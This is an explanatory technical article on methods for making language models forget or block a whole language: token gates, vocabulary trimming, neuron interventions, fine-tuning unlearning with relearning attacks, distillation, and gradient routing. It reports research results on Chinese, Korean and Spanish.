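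The edited model could still produce some Chinese. When the researchers asked for the numbers from one to three in Chinese, it gave pinyin instead of characters. When they asked for a Python function with Chinese comments, it wrote mostly in English, with an occasional Chinese character. Ji and colleagues concede that the method can't distinguish a legitimate request for Chinese from an unwanted switch. The edit is also easy to reverse, because dividing the weights by the same factors restores the original model.

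### Gates that block only misplaced text

Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, wanted to block Chinese only where it doesn't belong. They examined points where Qwen3-8B was prone to switch to another language. The most likely token was in the wrong language 56.74% of the time, so always choosing it would not solve the problem. However, at least one of the three most likely tokens was in the right language 99.29% of the time.

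The output weights are part of the explanation. A token's score depends on how well its weight vector matches the direction of the hidden state and on the vector's length, or norm. Tokens from languages with plenty of training data tend to have larger norms. In a conference poster, Zhang and colleagues show a Hebrew translation in which the Chinese word 更加 ("more") was the most likely token at 26%, followed by a Hebrew prefix at 20%. When they divided each score by the token's norm, the Hebrew prefix became the most likely at 44%, and the Chinese tokens dropped out of the top ten.

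This correction can't help when both languages have large norms, as English and Chinese do. The researchers therefore used the corrected scores to train a gate, a small two-layer network that reads the model's final hidden state and predicts which of four groups of tokens may come next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, or all other scripts. They trained the gate on about 78,000 samples in over 200 languages and left the model unchanged.

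During generation, the gate bans Latin tokens, or Chinese and Japanese tokens, when it predicts that they don't belong. It never bans symbols or other scripts, and it always permits the script of the preceding word. It bans nothing if none of the model's most likely tokens belong to a permitted group.

On translations that should contain no Latin letters, the share of Qwen3-8B's responses with stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 4.5% to 0.1%, and the share with stray Latin letters fell from 12.1% to 2.0%. Translation quality stayed the same. The gate adds about 0.4% to the computation for each token, and Alibaba uses it in its production system for Qwen.

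The gate also removes some legitimate language mixing. Among sentences where Latin letters were acceptable, it cut the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing them from 46.3% to 25.9%, below the 38.4% found in reference translations. In a separate test, the gate allowed 86.7% of the switches to English that human judges considered natural.

With the gate, the model can still read Chinese, and it can write Chinese when the context requires it. The gate is therefore useful for a chatbot but unsuitable for erasure. Because it works by script, it also misses slips from Spanish into English, which both use the Latin alphabet.

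### Trimming the vocabulary

Vocabulary trimming deletes tokens and their rows in the embedding table from the model. *The Ups and Downs of Large Language Model Inference with Vocabulary Trimming* (2023) compared two ways to choose which tokens to keep. One keeps all tokens in the desired language's script, and the other keeps only tokens that occur in a sample of that language. The paper notes that selecting by script is less practical when many languages share an alphabet.

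Singkul applied the script rule to Qwen's tokenizer, keeping Thai and English, and retained 108,232 of its 151,936 tokens. The trimmed model generates text as it would if the removed tokens were banned, because softmax runs only over the remaining tokens. Unlike a ban, trimming also changes the model's input. Chinese text no longer maps to its usual tokens, so the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces, often single bytes.

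The six other scripts that Singkul tested, including Chinese, then needed 1.3 to 5 times as many tokens, but every sentence still decoded to the original text. The model can therefore still receive Chinese, and in principle it could write it byte by byte. It probably understands Chinese less well, since common characters rarely appeared in this form during training, but Singkul tested the models' performance only on languages they were meant to keep. Pinyin is unaffected because the rule always keeps Latin tokens. If it removed them, Thai text would lose 3.5% to 6.6% of its tokens with most tokenizers, because it contains foreign names, web addresses and English words.

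The script rule hardly affects the languages being kept. Across six models and 11 languages, answers to a reading test were the same with and without the rule in 61 of 66 cases, and differed on one question in the other five.

Keeping only the tokens that appear in a text sample removes far more rows, often around 90%, but it can break the tokenizer. The tokenizer builds a long token by merging two shorter ones, which may never appear on their own in the sample. If the developer deletes them, the tokenizer can no longer produce the long token, even though its row is still there. For German text with Qwen's tokenizer, the usual check predicted that 2.4% of tokens in new text would split differently, but the real figure was 7.1%. Singkul fixed this by also keeping the shorter tokens, which typically adds 5.9% to the number of rows.

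This rule could in principle separate Spanish from English, since a sample of English text would contain few specifically Spanish tokens. But it keeps all single characters, so the model could still spell Spanish words letter by letter. It may also make the model worse at the language the developer wants to keep. With a sample of 4,000 lines of English, bits per character on new English text rose by as much as 23.3%.

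### Neuron Adjust

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, propose two methods that act inside the feed-forward layers. Neuron Adjust starts from the observation that many neurons serve several skills, so switching them off can do widespread damage. It changes a neuron's value only when that value looks typical of the skill to be forgotten:

1. Run the forget set and the retain set through the model. For each neuron, record the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of its value before the activation function, separately for the two sets. Treat both distributions as normal.
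2. Rank the neurons by how much their mean on the forget set exceeds their mean on the retain set, and select the top few percent.
3. When the model runs, calculate how probable a selected neuron's current value *v* is under each distribution. Call these probability densities *p*<sub>f</sub> for the forget set and *p*<sub>r</sub> for the retain set. If *p*<sub>r</sub> is at least as high as *p*<sub>f</sub>, leave *v* alone.
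4. Otherwise, with probability *p*<sub>f</sub> / (*p*<sub>f</sub> + *p*<sub>r</sub>), replace *v* with *μ*<sub>r</sub> − *σ*<sub>r</sub>(*v* − *μ*<sub>f</sub>) / *σ*<sub>f</sub>.

Suppose a neuron has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on Chinese text, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the other languages. A value of 2.5 is one standard deviation above the Chinese mean. The corresponding value for the other languages would be 1, but the formula mirrors it around their mean and gives −1. The method replaces 2.5 with −1 about 97% of the time, because 2.5 is far more typical of Chinese than of the other languages.

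The paper describes this mirroring as an adaptive penalty. If the method only shifted the value to 1, the neuron would still signal that something is above average. Mirroring reverses the signal, so the later layers receive misleading information.

### Key Space Detection

Neuron Adjust treats each neuron separately, whereas Key Space Detection works on all the neurons in a layer together. Their activations, just before the layer converts them into its output, form a list of numbers that the paper calls a key vector. Prompts that require the same skill tend to produce similar key vectors.

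To find the region that belongs to a skill, the researchers run the forget set through the model and record the key vector at the last token of each prompt. They calculate each neuron's mean and standard deviation and draw a box that extends *α* standard deviations from the mean in every dimension. At each step of generation, a program checks whether the current key vector is inside the box, which requires every neuron to be within its range. If it is, the program stops the model and returns "Your query is not valid."

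The value of *α* determines how much the method blocks. In the last layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B, a box built from school mathematics problems contained nearly all such problems when *α* was 15, and no programming prompts until *α* exceeded 20. Any value in between would separate the two sets, but the paper has no automatic way to find a good setting. Preparing either method for this model took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

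### Erasing seven languages, one at a time

Li, Sun and Weng tested both methods on Llama-3-8B with MLQA, a benchmark of questions about passages in English, German, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Hindi. They used the passages in one language as the forget set, then measured performance in all seven. Neuron Adjust changed 5% of the neurons.

The results form a seven-by-seven heatmap. Each row shows how much performance fell in each of the seven languages after the model was supposed to forget one of them.

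Neuron Adjust mostly damaged only the target language when that was English, Spanish or Hindi. When the target was German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, at least one other language also got significantly worse. The researchers suggest that the model uses a shared set of neuron values for these languages. Key Space Detection made the model forget most target languages substantially, and it damaged the other languages less than Neuron Adjust did. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by less than 5% with either method.

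The good result for Spanish may be partly due to the languages MLQA leaves out. Switching off Spanish-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 did the most damage to French, and MLQA has no French, Italian or Portuguese. MLQA has no Japanese either, but Neuron Adjust still hurt at least one other language when blocking Chinese, so the missing languages can't explain that poor result.

The comparison between the methods also needs some caution. The researchers chose *α* to make Key Space Detection forget at least as well as Neuron Adjust, so only the difference in side effects is informative. They reported the best of three runs for each experiment.

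The MMLU scores raise a more serious doubt about whether either method blocks a whole language. MMLU's questions are in English, so a model that had lost English should fail most of them, but accuracy fell by less than 5% even when English was the language to forget. Both methods therefore seem to have blocked something narrower than English, perhaps the kind of passage and question found in MLQA. A block built from Chinese MLQA passages might also fail to block Chinese poetry or text messages.

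### Why abstaining scores well but erases nothing

A benchmark counts a refusal as a wrong answer. If Key Space Detection detects every Chinese prompt in the test and returns its error message, the Chinese score falls to zero, just as it would if the model had lost the language. The model processes prompts outside the box exactly as before, so its performance on them cannot change. The method can therefore score almost perfectly on both measures just by distinguishing the test sets. A simple program that refused any prompt containing Chinese characters would presumably do about as well on the Chinese part of MLQA.

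The model's knowledge of Chinese remains in the weights. The check relies on this knowledge, because the intact model has to process the Chinese prompt before the prompt's key vector can fall inside the box. If the check were removed, the loss on Chinese text would be the same as in the original model.

Neuron Adjust does disrupt the model's internal processing, but it also stops working as soon as someone switches it off. In either case, recovering the language takes no training, so a relearning attack is unnecessary. Such a block may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, since its users cannot reach the code, but anyone who can download the model can run it without the block.

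## Can fine-tuning make a model forget a language for good?

Fine-tuning can ruin a small model's Korean within 100 training steps and leave its English almost intact, but the Korean returns quickly if someone trains the model on Korean text again. The main evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who tried to remove Korean from a model trained on English and Korean. The erasure lasted only when they transferred the model's remaining abilities to a new or heavily damaged network, which takes a large share of the compute needed to train a model from scratch.

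### A model with two languages

The model is a scaled-down version of Google's Gemma 2, with 100 million parameters in 14 layers. The researchers trained it on a billion tokens of English from educational web pages and a billion tokens of Korean web text. They also trained an oracle with the same architecture on the English text alone.

Before any unlearning, the model had a loss of 4.94 on unseen English text and 3.47 on unseen Korean text, which correspond to perplexities of about 139 and 32. The lower Korean loss doesn't mean the model was better at Korean, because the tokenizer probably cuts Korean into smaller pieces, and the rest of a half-finished word is easier to guess than a new word. A perplexity of 139 is poor for English, so the model had learned its languages only roughly.

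The embedding table also makes up an unusually large share of this model. It holds 320 numbers for each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary, or about 82 million parameters. Much of the model's Korean may therefore be in the table rows for Korean tokens. The table is a much smaller share of larger models, so a language may be harder or easier to remove from them.

The researchers repeated most of their tests on arithmetic, aiming to remove multiplication and division from a model with 300 million parameters while keeping addition and subtraction. Where both experiments agree, the result is less likely to be specific to Korean.

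### Three ways to train a language away

Lee and colleagues compared three fine-tuning methods. Each minimises the sum of two terms, one that worsens the model's performance on the forget set and one that preserves its performance on the retain set.

Gradient difference (GradDiff) uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss for both terms and puts a minus sign in front of the first:

*L* = −*L*<sub>forget</sub> + *L*<sub>retain</sub>

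Minimising this sum raises the Korean loss and keeps the English loss low. The Korean loss has no upper limit, because the model can always make the correct token less likely. Training therefore never reaches a point where Korean counts as forgotten.

Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) gives the model a definite target, which is to treat every token as equally likely whenever the text is Korean:

*L* = *L*<sub>uniform</sub> + *L*<sub>retain</sub>

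The first term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far the model's predictions on Korean text are from a uniform distribution. For distributions *p* and *q* it equals Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), which is zero when they are identical. A model that reaches the uniform target has a Korean loss of about 12.45, the natural logarithm of 256,000.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the hidden states inside the model instead of its predictions:

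*L* = *L*<sub>misdirect</sub> + *L*<sub>preserve</sub>

The first term pushes the hidden states for Korean text in chosen layers towards a random direction, while the second keeps the hidden states for English text close to those of the original model. Each term measures the mean squared difference between the hidden states and their target. The Korean experiment applied the method to layers 5 to 11, so the later layers should receive much the same meaningless signal for any Korean sentence.

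GradDiff and MaxEnt ran for 100 steps, with four text samples in each batch, and RMU ran for 500. The researchers tried eight learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. The table shows the results for the lowest and highest rates.

| Method | Learning rate | English loss | Korean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 4.94 | 3.47 |
| GradDiff | 0.00001 | 5.03 | 30.56 |
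| GradDiff | 0.00008 | 5.08 | 35.13 |
| MaxEnt | 0.00001 | 4.94 | 11.33 |
| MaxEnt | 0.00008 | 4.99 | 12.38 |
| RMU | 0.00001 | 5.46 | 7.27 |
| RMU | 0.00008 | 9.85 | 11.28 |

MaxEnt looks best. At the higher learning rate, its Korean predictions are almost uniform and its English perplexity rises only from 139 to 147. RMU damages English at every setting, raising its perplexity to 235 at the lowest learning rate and to about 19,000 at the highest, where the model has lost both languages.

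GradDiff produces by far the highest Korean loss, but that loss is far above what random guessing would give, so it isn't evidence that GradDiff erased more Korean than MaxEnt.

### The Korean comes back

In the relearning attack, the researchers trained the model on Korean text for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean in the original training data. They ran the attack at ten learning rates and measured the loss every five steps. They describe this as a much stronger attacker than other unlearning studies assume.

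Models treated with any of the three methods relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. The methods had suppressed Korean without removing it, even though the losses in the table made the removal look thorough.

Two methods designed to resist relearning also failed against the longer attacks. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the model's outputs, so that a little fine-tuning should not restore the ability. Representation noising (RepNoise) adds noise to the hidden states associated with the forget set. Both were less effective after 500 steps of relearning than after none or 40, and the researchers found the decline significant.

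Work from 2026 reports similar weaknesses in other attempts to erase knowledge by fine-tuning, though none of it concerns a whole language. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a way to make a model forget everything outside a chosen domain. After the model was fine-tuned again on only 400 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, attacks on it succeeded about 40% of the time. The paper recommends the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards, which rules out any model whose weights anyone can download.

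### Imitating a model that never saw Korean

These failures may occur because the training targets are crude. A model that had never learned Korean would not spread its probability evenly over 256,000 tokens or systematically avoid the right answer. Fine-tuning might remove the language if the targets realistically matched what such a model would predict.

Lee and colleagues trained the bilingual model to copy their oracle by minimising the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. This took one pass through the English and Korean data, far more training than the 100 steps used for GradDiff or MaxEnt.

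They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the oracle in the same way. This gave them three models with nearly identical outputs: the oracle, a fresh copy of it, and a formerly bilingual imitator. Under the relearning attack, the imitator quickly regained its Korean, while the oracle and the fresh copy learned it slowly and at about the same speed. This difference appeared at every learning rate and in the arithmetic experiment.

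The fresh copy makes this result convincing because it had the same teacher as the imitator and learned from the same kind of text. Copying the oracle therefore doesn't by itself make Korean easy to learn. The two copies differed in their starting weights, so the imitator must have kept something from its bilingual training that its predictions no longer showed. Better training targets for Korean text might reduce side effects, but they can't guarantee that Korean is removed.

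Bruce Lee, the study's first author, offers an explanation in a later personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Most unlearning methods change the weights very little, so the structure that supports the language survives. When someone trains the model on Korean again, reconnecting that structure to the output is easier than building a new one. Lee says he has no formal argument that this must happen, although it fits the experiments.

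### Distilling into an empty network

The fresh copy also suggests a remedy. It behaved like the oracle and was just as slow to learn Korean, because it had only ever seen the oracle's predictions. A developer with a large bilingual model has no oracle to copy, but can use a model whose Korean has been suppressed as a substitute. Lee and colleagues call this method Unlearn-and-Distill:

1. Fine-tune the original model with GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU until it no longer predicts Korean well but still predicts English.
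2. Create a new network with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Train the new network to match the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the next token, on the original mixture of English and Korean text.

The third step is distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher's predictions are informative on English text, so the student learns English from them, but they are close to noise on Korean text. A MaxEnt teacher, for example, gives almost every token the same probability, so the student gets little information about which Korean word follows which.

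*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that, with all three unlearning methods, the students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers did. In some cases, their relearning curves came close to the oracle's.

The remedy depends on how well the unwanted skill is suppressed in the teacher's predictions, because the student can learn from any traces that remain. In the arithmetic experiment, a teacher treated with RMU still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, while one treated with MaxEnt solved 1.3% and 80%. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less well than the other students, but better than its own teacher.

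Such traces can be hard to see. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned a numerical task from a teacher's next-token probabilities, even though the experimenters had filtered digits and the words of the task prompt out of the training text. But that student was already trained. Lee's essay cites earlier work in which this kind of hidden transfer occurred only when teacher and student started from the same weights, so a randomly initialised student should be safer.

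### Damaging the model instead of replacing it

Training an empty network is expensive because it has to learn English all over again. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a compromise, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher. The damage follows this formula:

*θ*<sub>perturbed</sub> = (1 − *α*) *θ*<sub>suppressed</sub> + *αβN*

*θ*<sub>suppressed</sub> stands for the model's weights after unlearning, and *N* for random numbers like those used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient *α*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of each old weight that is removed. The noise scale *β* sets the size of the random numbers that replace it. The model is unchanged when *α* is 0. When both parameters are 1, the student starts as a randomly initialised network, as in Unlearn-and-Distill.

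Suppose a weight is 0.10 and the random number is −0.05. With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.05), or 0.037. Shrinking the old weight accounts for 0.060 of the change, and the noise for only 0.003. At the settings the researchers used most, UNDO therefore mainly shrinks the weights. They found that *β* mattered much less than *α*, and that shrinking without any noise can also work.

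After the damage, the student learns from the undamaged teacher until it reaches at least 95% of the teacher's performance on English, or has gone through the pretraining data once. To measure resistance to relearning, the researchers used a scale on which the fine-tuned model scores 0 and the oracle scores 1:

robustness = (*P*<sub>UNDO</sub> − *P*<sub>unlearned</sub>) / (*P*<sub>oracle</sub> − *P*<sub>unlearned</sub>)

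*P* is the performance on the forget set after the attack. If the attack brought the Korean loss down to 4.0 in the fine-tuned model, 6.0 in the oracle and 5.0 in the UNDO model, the robustness would be 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

The researchers tested 11 values of *α* from 0.1 to 0.8, with *β* fixed at 0.1. At higher values, the student relearned Korean more slowly but needed more training to recover its English. Even *α* = 0.2 noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean. For multiplication and division, relearning slowed meaningfully only once *α* reached about 0.55.

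To compare the methods directly, they set *α* to 0.6 and attacked each model for 40 and for 500 steps. GradDiff and MaxEnt initially balanced losing Korean and retaining English well, but deteriorated rapidly. UNDO resisted both attacks better than any other method they tested, including SAM and RepNoise, though not quite as well as the oracle.

### What removal costs

Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the amount of training, so reaching even half of the retrained model's robustness should take about 30% to 40% of the compute for retraining.

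The true saving in computation is probably smaller, because the researchers counted training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher to get its predictions. If the teacher is as large as the student, running it adds about a third of the computation of an ordinary training step, by a common rule of thumb, so 60% to 80% of the steps would take about 80% to 107% of the computation. A developer could avoid part of this by storing the teacher's predictions, but only if the student trains on the same data more than once.

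The method was also hard to apply to a larger model. The researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Gemma-2-2B, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Their resources limited them to distilling on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the original amount. The table shows how far the model's general knowledge, measured on the MMLU benchmark, recovered when they shrank its weights without adding noise.

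| Mixing coefficient *α* | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. The value of *α* that had worked well for Korean left this model without measurable general knowledge. The researchers settled on an *α* of 0.25, which made the hazardous knowledge harder to relearn. However, competing methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general performance, so UNDO did not have the clear advantage it had shown on Korean and arithmetic.

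They attribute this to the short distillation and expect better results from AI companies, which have the original data and far more computing power. That is plausible, because the Korean model needed about 35% of its pretraining data to recover from *α* = 0.6. But 35% of 2 trillion tokens is 700 billion, and no experiment has shown that the method works at that scale.

UNDO might need less compute if the damage were more selective. Its formula shrinks every weight by the same proportion, whether the weight serves Korean, English or both. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the distance between a model's old and new weights is a poor guide to its resistance. A large change can break the model if it falls mostly on weights that the retained abilities need. Changing mainly the weights that matter for the forget set can make a model robust with a smaller change.

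Methods for finding Korean-specific neurons or weights could help decide where to add the damage. But they miss much of what a language depends on, and whatever they miss would survive in the student. The student might also recover some Korean from the teacher's predictions, because the two share some of their weights.

### Is distillation just a way of filtering data?

Critics of Unlearn-and-Distill object that if a developer is willing to train a network from scratch, it may be simpler to delete the Korean text from the training data first. They argue that a teacher treated with a method like RMU roughly does one of two things: it outputs noise on text that resembles the material to be forgotten, and it makes its usual predictions on other text. Distilling from such a teacher has much the same effect as filtering the data with a classifier, and it takes nearly as much compute as pretraining.

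The objection is hard to answer for Korean itself, because a few lines of code can find nearly every document in Korean script. Someone who wanted a model without Korean and could afford a full training run would have little reason to unlearn and distil.

Unlearning is easier to defend over data filtering when the knowledge to be removed is harder to recognise than a language. Lee and colleagues point out that their unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, while a filter has to classify every document. This advantage is real but smaller than it sounds, because a developer could train a classifier on the same small labelled sample and use it to filter the rest.

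A stronger argument for distilling an unlearned model, rather than training a new one on filtered data, is that developers can test the unlearning first. They can adjust it until the fine-tuned model no longer shows the unwanted ability, and only then distill the model. With filtered data, they don't know whether the filter was good enough until the new model has finished training.

Filtering Korean out of the training text is not enough if the new model learns from the predictions of a teacher model that can still produce Korean. For example, an English sentence might say that the Korean word for water is "mul". A filter that looks for Korean script would let this through, because the word is written in Latin letters. A model trained on the text itself would learn only the transcription. But a student trained to match the original bilingual model's predictions would also learn some Korean,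 because those predictions include the Korean spelling as a likely continuation. Using a teacher with suppressed Korean avoids the problem, provided that the suppression also works in the middle of English sentences.

AI companies often distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. If they already plan to do this, adding an unlearning step beforehand would add little expense. In the Korean experiment, however, the teacher and student were the same size, so it doesn't show how well the method works in the more common case where the student is smaller.

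### Letting a language fade

Another way to erase Korean would be to stop training on it and continue with English, which might gradually overwrite it. Neural networks often lose abilities this way. The closest test from 2026 involves speech recognition instead of text. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) simulated children who are adopted abroad and lose their first language.

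In one set of experiments, models with 109 million parameters were trained to transcribe one language, then switched abruptly to another. One model trained on German for 8,400 updates and then only on French. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript had fallen to 25.9%. A model that received scrambled input instead of real audio scored 25.4%, so the German recordings were barely improving the first model's predictions.

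After training the model on French for a long time, the researchers taught it German again. It reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than a model that had learned only French. It also needed 12.8% fewer updates than a model that had learned English before French, so most of the advantage came from having learned German in particular, rather than any second language.

The remaining traces were concentrated in the first four of the 12 layers that process the audio. When the researchers swapped these layers for those of a model that had never been trained on German, the head start shrank more than when they swapped later layers. This fits the idea that training tends to leave early layers unchanged because later layers build on them.

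Judged by relearning speed, a head start of 14% is close to removal. The Korean imitator did much worse, although it also had long additional training. One possible reason is that the imitator was still trained on Korean text while it learned to copy the oracle, whereas the speech model received no more German audio. Another is that the speech model had never learned German very well. It still got 13.8% of words wrong at the switch, compared with 6.2% for a model that finished training on German.

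The result therefore doesn't show that a mature multilingual model would lose Korean if its developer trained it on English for long enough. The model would also lose any other language missing from the new data, so the developer would have to include every language worth keeping. The French training was also a full training run, so this approach saves no compute compared with distillation.

### Can removal ever be cheap?

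In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee concludes that fine-tuning probably can't make a model forget a language for good, at least for models built as they are today. He argues that training produces weights useful for prediction, and that the same weights end up serving many abilities. Something people regard as a single ability is not a separate part of the network, so removing it means rebuilding much of the structure around it. On this view, the search for an unlearning method that is robust and needs little compute may be misguided.

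He also warns that although a model must be damaged enough to lose an ability, damage does not guarantee the loss. The amount of damage required probably varies with the model and the ability. Developers would still have to run relearning attacks on the repaired model.

Lee is somewhat more pessimistic than the evidence warrants. His study tested about six methods on small models, and newer methods do better in some settings. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a step to RMU that targets minor components of the hidden states. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a relearning attack recovered less of the hazardous knowledge after this combination than after RMU alone, and general performance changed little. Those tests covered particular areas of knowledge. A language may be harder to remove because it affects every sentence a model reads or writes in it.

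Lee accepts that a method that takes little compute may be enough if nobody is likely to try hard to recover the ability. If the ability must be removed permanently, he thinks it is more promising to decide before pretraining what might have to be removed, and to confine it to a small set of weights from the start.

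## Can a model be trained so that a language can be taken out later?

A developer can confine a language to a small part of a model during training and delete that part afterwards. Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish. The model ended up almost as bad at Spanish as if it had never seen any, even though the training labels had missed 1% of the Spanish text. They did not run a relearning attack on this model, so the experiment doesn't show how easily it could regain Spanish.

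### Leaving the language out of the training data

The simplest way to get a model without Spanish is to delete the Spanish text from the training data and train on the rest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried the same with dangerous text in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch without it. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and the models kept their useful abilities.

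Training on data from a filter that caught every Spanish sentence would produce the oracle model, but real filters miss some. If a filter labels whole documents, an English news article that quotes a politician in Spanish counts as English, and so does a forum thread in which one person replies in Spanish. A stricter filter would catch these pages but also discard their English text.

When Shilov and colleagues let even a few Spanish stories through the filter, the resulting model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly. They expect the problem to grow with scale, and cite work on attackers who plant harmful text in training data, which found that the number of planted samples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If stray Spanish works the same way, a larger training set needs a filter with a lower error rate. A whole language probably takes more examples to learn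 than a planted behaviour, so the comparison may exaggerate the danger.

Filtering also produces a single model with a fixed set of languages, so a company that wants one version with Spanish and one without has to train twice.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed training on all the text but controlling which weights can learn from it. In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. The training procedure computes the gradients backwards from the output: the derivative of the loss *L* with respect to a unit *v* is a sum over all the units *u* that *v* feeds into. Gradient routing puts a factor *α* in front of each term:

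∂*L*/∂*v* = Σ *α*<sub>*vu*</sub> · (∂*L*/∂*u*) · (∂*u*/∂*v*)

The researcher chooses *α* for each piece of training text. A value of 1 leaves the connection as it is, and 0 prevents the model from learning from that text through the connection. The model still uses all its weights to make the prediction, so the method restricts only what it learns.

In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and sent the updates for the word "California" through a single number of the hidden state in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed none of these. Related material had gathered in the same place without any label, an effect the researchers call absorption. This effect is the main reason to prefer routing to filtering when labels are incomplete.

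They then tested routing for unlearning on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland, about 20% of the data. The researchers added neurons to certain layers, routed tokens from the forget stories to them during training, then deleted the neurons and repaired the model with a little fine-tuning on the other stories. When only some of the forget stories were labeled, routing raised the loss on the forget set more than filtering did, even after a relearning attack with 64 forget stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering resisted the attack best, and routing did no better than RMU, a fine-tuning method, once the researchers corrected for the general damage it had caused.

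That damage was a serious weakness. In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on virology text by 1.69 and the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, so the model had evidently come to rely on them for ordinary text too. A short repair brought the web loss to within 0.03 of its original value.

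### How Selective Gradient Masking works

Shilov and colleagues changed the method so that the model learns to work without the part that the developer will delete. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), has these steps in the Spanish experiment:

1. Divide every layer into forget parameters and retain parameters. One of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer are for Spanish, and the rest are for English. The Spanish part is one thirty-second of each layer, or about 1.2 million of the model's 64 million parameters.
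2. Sort the training text into labelled Spanish, labelled English and unlabelled text. The unlabelled group is for anything the classifier is unsure about.
3. On labelled Spanish, let the model predict with all its parameters, but set the gradients of the retain parameters to zero. Only the forget parameters learn.
4. On labelled English, set the forget parameters to zero before the model makes its prediction. Only the retain parameters learn, and they learn to manage alone.
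5. On unlabelled text, train as usual, with every parameter taking part and every parameter learning.
6. After training, set the forget parameters to zero for good.

SGTM also blocks learning at a different point from the earlier method. Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient at the neurons' activations. This stops the error signal from travelling further back through those neurons, which distorts learning in other parts of the model, and it still lets the forget text update the weights that write the neurons' output back to the hidden state. SGTM avoids both problems by computing all gradients normally and then discarding the ones for the retain parameters in every layer.

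The embedding table is an exception. Spanish uses many tokens that English lacks, so Shilov and colleagues let both languages update the table. It has 50,257 rows of 512 numbers and makes up about 40% of this model. The deletion step doesn't change the table, so the model keeps whatever the table learned from Spanish.

### Taking Spanish out of children's stories

The training data came from TinyStories, a collection of simple English children's stories written by a language model. The researchers had Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, translate all of them into Spanish. The Spanish text came to more tokens than the English (718 million versus 466 million) because the tokenizer was built mainly for English.

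The researchers had made the translations themselves, so they knew the language of every story and could introduce labelling errors on purpose. In the version without errors, they labelled all of the Spanish and a quarter of the English. They then removed the labels from a growing share of the Spanish. The filtered models trained on everything except the labelled Spanish, so their training data still included any Spanish without a label.

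At every error rate above zero, SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than filtering or the original form of gradient routing. Its English loss was lower than the original form's but higher than filtering's.

In the clearest comparison, 1% of the Spanish (about 7 million tokens) was unlabelled. SGTM's final Spanish loss was almost the same as that of a model trained with a perfect filter. Its English was slightly worse, about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of training. A generally weaker model would also have a higher Spanish loss, so the researchers compared the methods at checkpoints with equal English loss, and SGTM's Spanish loss was still higher.

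In a further set of runs, the researchers also mislabelled some English as Spanish. A filter discards such text, whereas SGTM trains the forget parameters on it. SGTM's advantage over filtering on Spanish was largest when between 40% and 80% of the Spanish was labelled as Spanish. The advantage disappeared when all of it was, so filtering makes more sense for someone with a perfect language classifier.

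### How much Spanish leaks into the English part

Shilov and colleagues turned these losses into a measure of leakage. They trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish, and recorded the Spanish loss that each amount produced. For any SGTM model, they could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Leakage is this amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish the SGTM model had seen:

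leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, its Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.007. A filter's leakage is always 1, because the model learns normally from the Spanish that the filter misses. A filter would have had to catch about 99.87% of the Spanish to match SGTM with 80% of it labelled.

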